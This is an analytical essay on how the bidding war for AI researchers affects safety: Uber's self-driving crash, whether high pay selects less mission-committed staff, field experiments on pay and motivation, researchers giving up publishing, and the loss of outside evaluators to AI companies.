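The talent war contributed to the crash in the sense that Uber probably wouldn't have had so many cars on the road by 2018 without the people it hired from Carnegie Mellon. But the same is true of Uber's money and its Volvos, and a company can hire a team quickly and still supervise it well.

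None of the three finance models explains the failures well. Levandowski had been gone for about five months when Uber stopped putting two people in each car, so the decision wasn't a mistake he had left behind. Uber's pay bill didn't threaten it with bankruptcy. Bénabou and Tirole's argument fits best, since managers could count miles driven more easily than they could measure how alert an operator was. But no evidence shows that Uber chose its targets to attract or keep staff.

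Competition to launch a product is a better explanation. The New York Times reported days after the crash that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles. Uber's staff were preparing to show the cars to the new chief executive in April, and the company hoped to offer rides without a human driver by the end of the year. A company that far behind would have felt pressure to be less careful even if nobody had left Google or Carnegie Mellon.

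The talent war may have made this worse by disrupting the unit's leadership and occupying its managers with a lawsuit for a year. The safety board mentions neither in its findings. It describes a company that could have put a second person in each car, watched its operators' recordings and appointed a safety manager, all for far less than it paid for Otto.

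## Does higher pay change who does the work?

High pay can change who becomes a researcher at a company as well as how researchers behave once they work there. If it attracts people who care less about safety, the company could become less careful even if no one there changes their mind. Under the rule described earlier for deciding whether to speak up, someone who cares less about a danger sees less good in reporting it, so a smaller risk to her shares is enough to keep her quiet.

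### Missionaries and mercenaries

In July 2025, after Meta had hired several of his researchers, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to WIRED. Soon afterwards, Dario Amodei made a similar argument, quoted by Burleigh, that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", by which he meant commitment to a company's mission. He suspected "selection effects", meaning that the people who accept such offers are not the most committed. Both men wanted their staff to turn down Meta's offers, so they had a reason to say this whether or not it was true.

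By August 2026 Amodei reportedly had the same worry about newer employees at his own company. The interview question about Anthropic's stock falling to zero seems aimed at this problem. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it comes up in a culture interview that every candidate has with an employee, and one applicant recalled that the hypothetical fall happened because the company had given up its AI ambitions for safety reasons. Two former employees said the interview had not always included the question, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, suggest that candidates were hearing it by 2025.

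People who doubt that money drives out conviction can point to Anthropic, which reportedly pays more than any other lab and still employs many people who worry about AI. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took Jan Leike's move there from OpenAI that year as a sign that a company's safety record could help it recruit. A researcher can also care about both pay and safety, and one who would have joined Anthropic for half the salary doesn't care less about safety because the company pays her more.

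The doubters also argue that anyone can claim to have convictions. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews, and the founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg that this makes sense if it raises a salary by $200,000. One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If that is typical, the question favours good actors over candid people, though the company needs candid staff to report bad news. Axios reports that interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced, and a past action is somewhat harder to invent than a feeling about the future.

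### When pay filters for commitment

What a person gives up is a more reliable sign of commitment. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) uses a model built on this idea to study health workers. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it might apply to AI.

Suppose 300 researchers are considering working for an AI company with a safety mission. A hundred are ordinary researchers with other offers of $0.5 million a year, a hundred are able researchers with offers of $1.5 million, and a hundred are stars with offers of $2.5 million. Each researcher values working for the mission at between nothing and $1 million a year, and these values are spread evenly within each group. A researcher applies if the company's pay plus the value she puts on the mission exceeds her other offer.

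| Company's pay | Who applies | Average value that applicants put on the mission | Average among the most talented applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 ordinary, 50 able | $583,000 | $750,000 (able) |
| $2 million | 100 ordinary, 100 able, 50 stars | $550,000 | $750,000 (stars) |
| $3 million | All 300 | $500,000 | $500,000 (stars) |

When a company raises pay from $1 million to $2 million, its average applicant is less committed to its mission. But if it hires only the most talented applicants, it gets better researchers who are just as committed as before, because a star who accepts $2 million when she could earn $2.5 million elsewhere must care about the mission. At $3 million the company outbids everyone else, so taking the job no longer shows that she cares about the mission.

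In this model, commitment depends on how a company's pay compares with rival offers, not on how high the pay is. If every company pays about $10 million, one that pays slightly less than its rivals can still expect its recruits to believe in it. The selection problem is therefore worst for the highest bidder. In 2025 that was Meta, at least for the few people it wanted most. By 2026 it was reportedly Anthropic, so Amodei had more reason to worry about his own recruits than a year earlier.

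### Three field experiments

Economists have tested whether better rewards attract less public-spirited people, though in jobs very unlike AI research.

In 2011 Mexico's government recruited 350 agents to help some of its poorest municipalities get public services. The programme randomly chose 65 recruitment sites to offer 5,000 pesos a month (about $500), while 41 others offered 3,750 pesos (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, *Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013). Applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and motivation.

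When Zambia was creating a new civil-service job for community health workers in 2010, recruitment posters emphasised the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer in half of 48 districts, and service to the community in the other half. No poster mentioned pay. The recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference between the groups should come from who had applied.

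The Ugandan experiment studied the recruitment of part-time health promoters for BRAC, a large charity. Promoters are not paid to give health advice and check on pregnant women, but they earn money by selling products such as soap and painkillers. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some women saw a leaflet saying promoters earned up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), while others saw "up to 30,000" or "at least 7,000". The job and its real rewards were the same for everyone.

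| Experiment | Motivation of applicants | After hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico: higher salary | Slightly higher on a questionnaire about public service, but 51% had done charity work in the past year, against 60% at the lower salary | More people accepted the job; no data on performance |
| Zambia: career prospects | Lower on average, but just as high among the most talented | 29% more household visits, and 25% fewer underweight young children |
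| Uganda: highest advertised earnings | Former health volunteers were less likely to apply | 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years than the lowest-earnings group, and fewer health checks |

The Mexican result is weaker than it first appears. Applicants could easily agree with a statement about compassion on a job application, and they didn't know whether the government would use their answers to choose among them. Doing charity work takes more effort than agreeing with a statement, but applicants could exaggerate that too. Other measures gave mixed results. Applicants at the better-paid sites put slightly more into a shared pot in a hypothetical game, for example, but were slightly less likely to belong to a political party.

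### Why the results differ

Women who saw the highest pay figure on the Ugandan leaflets were more likely to believe that earning money mattered more in the job than helping the community (about 47 percent, against 40 percent). *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) concludes that this impression put off the most public-spirited candidates. BRAC's programme was new to these villages, so people had little else to judge the job by. The highest figure was also nearly 29 times the lowest, whereas Mexico's higher salary was only a third above the lower one.

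The employers also chose differently. Zambian selection panels gave talent a lot of weight and hired near the top of their pool, where applicants from both groups were equally public-spirited. BRAC's recruiters had only two or three applicants for each vacancy, so a change in who applied would almost certainly change who was hired.

In the model that Dal Bó and colleagues use, the effect of higher pay also depends on how talent and motivation are related in the wider population. Higher pay lowers applicants' average motivation if the two are unrelated, but raises it if talented people tend to be more motivated. The results from Mexico fit the second case. Nobody knows which case applies to AI researchers.

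So many of the Ugandan women may also have quit simply because they earned less than they expected, which is how Ashraf and colleagues interpret the result. Someone who expected 200,000 shillings and earned far less might leave however much she cared about her neighbours' health. But *Does higher pay attract better applicants?*, Deserranno's early account of the experiment, reported that women who gave more to a health charity stayed longer, which suggests that motivation mattered too.

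AI researchers know far more about their employers than the Ugandan women did, so they probably infer less about the work from a large offer. The best-known companies can also choose from many applicants, as the Zambian panels could. In these two respects the Zambian study is the better comparison, and its results are reassuring.

The experiments are a weaker guide to hiring AI researchers. In Zambia, health workers' talent and public spirit both improved people's health, so it was reasonable to accept a little less of one for more of the other. A talented AI researcher with little interest in safety makes models more capable, which may add to the danger, yet she would look like an excellent hire on any measure of output similar to household visits. The experiments also can't show what happens when a job makes a person rich for life, because none of the jobs paid more than about $500 a month.

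### Paying to publish

Scientists sometimes give up money for freedom. The best-known evidence comes from *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004), which compared different job offers to the same person. Comparing salaries across scientists would hide the trade, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for work, and 66 of them had two or more research offers, for a total of 166 offers.

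Offers that gave a biologist more scientific freedom, such as permission to publish or to continue an earlier project, came with lower salaries. Stern's early draft puts the average salary discount for permission to publish at 25 percent, while Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, put it at roughly 20 percent. Both figures are uncertain because more than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, leaving perhaps a dozen that didn't for comparison.

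Whether a bidding war can get researchers to give up the freedom to publish depends on how much pay they would forgo to keep it, and how that amount changes with income. Suppose one AI company offers a researcher $8 million a year and lets her publish, and another offers $10 million but doesn't. If she would give up a quarter of her pay to publish, she takes the $8 million, because $10 million without publishing is worth the same to her as $7.5 million with it. If publishing is worth a fixed $200,000 to her, she takes the $10 million. The biologists Stern studied had average offers of little more than $60,000, so their choices can't show which assumption is more realistic for her.

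Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay. A company that wants secrecy may therefore not need to pay researchers more to give up publishing, because it can hire people who don't care about it. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, similarly found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about science for its own sake and more about salary.

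*The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach's survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that more able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing. Companies bidding for star AI researchers may therefore have to pay them the most not to publish.

The effect of higher pay also depends on why researchers publish. A researcher who publishes mainly to win a better job has less need of papers if rivals already know her work and are offering her millions. Money is less likely to make up for lost publications if she wants the public to know what she has found. A company that restricts papers and raises pay is therefore more likely to lose researchers who publish to inform the public, and they are also the most likely to insist on publishing an awkward result about safety. This is an inference from surveys of mostly young scientists, and no study has tested it at an AI company.

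### The people who check companies from outside

Companies also recruit from the universities, government institutes and nonprofit evaluators that might otherwise scrutinise them. In a Nature commentary, Sanders and Schneier warn that academia is losing its capacity for independent criticism as researchers leave. They cite an estimate, from a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers, that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

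That ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't measure how many people move. It would be the same if the chance rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Stanford's AI Index gives a better sense of scale. In 2011, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and academia in about equal numbers, but by 2022 about 71 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia. Most of that shift came before the largest pay offers, so the bidding war did not start it, though it may have sped it up.

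AI companies attract researchers with early access to new models as well as with salary. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas for AI companies. They point out that people inside the companies use models months ahead of anything the public can see. Scholars who stay outside keep their independence but may know too little about the newest systems to criticise them well. Universities would still have this problem if they matched the companies' salaries.

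Governments have a larger pay gap to overcome. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000. Anthropic was offering experienced software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 in August 2026, according to Fore, plus shares. Lazzaro suggests governments could instead appeal to people's wish to do good, but warns that this will seem insincere if they don't regulate the companies.

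People move in both directions between AI companies and outside safety organisations. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving had earlier left Google DeepMind for the British institute, and Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. There seems to be no public count of how many staff these organisations lose to companies or gain from them.

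High pay could also discourage criticism from people who never move. In the forum post *Akash's Shortform*, Akash argues that many people entering AI safety hope to work at a leading company one day, and rightly expect that a reputation for criticising the companies would ruin their chances. If so, each rise in pay gives students and nonprofit staff, as well as employees, more to lose by criticising. The post offers no data. Anthropic's hiring of Leike shows that a critic can still get a job, but he had criticised a competitor.

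### Critics outside or safety staff inside

A company that hires an outside safety researcher may make its models safer, but the public loses a critic. If an evaluator with 30 researchers loses three to a company with 300 safety staff, the evaluator shrinks by 10 percent while the company's safety team grows by 1 percent. The three may still do more good at the company, where they have more computing power and can fix problems instead of only describing them.

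Some safety work can be done only from outside the AI companies. METR told the public that Anthropic's published report on automated research was more reassuring than the private version. Anthropic's own safety researchers could not easily have done that, even if the company had hired a hundred more. However, no outside critic could have changed how OpenAI monitored its models before the Hugging Face break-in. The two employees who warned about the monitoring were better placed to change it, but even they failed.

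The case for staying outside AI companies is therefore strongest for researchers at organisations that those companies give access to. Only six METR employees had special access at Anthropic, so losing two or three of them could set back a kind of review that hardly anyone else can do. The case is weaker for a professor who has never tested a frontier model and has no way to get access to one. A company with very few safety staff may also gain far more from its next hire than Anthropic would.

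Some of the money could eventually help outsiders. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, and employees who have sold their shares can afford to work for a nonprofit or a government. But an evaluator that relies on donations from people who still hold Anthropic stock would have a reason to go easy on the company. It could reduce this conflict of interest by asking donors to sell their shares first, or by letting someone else evaluate Anthropic.
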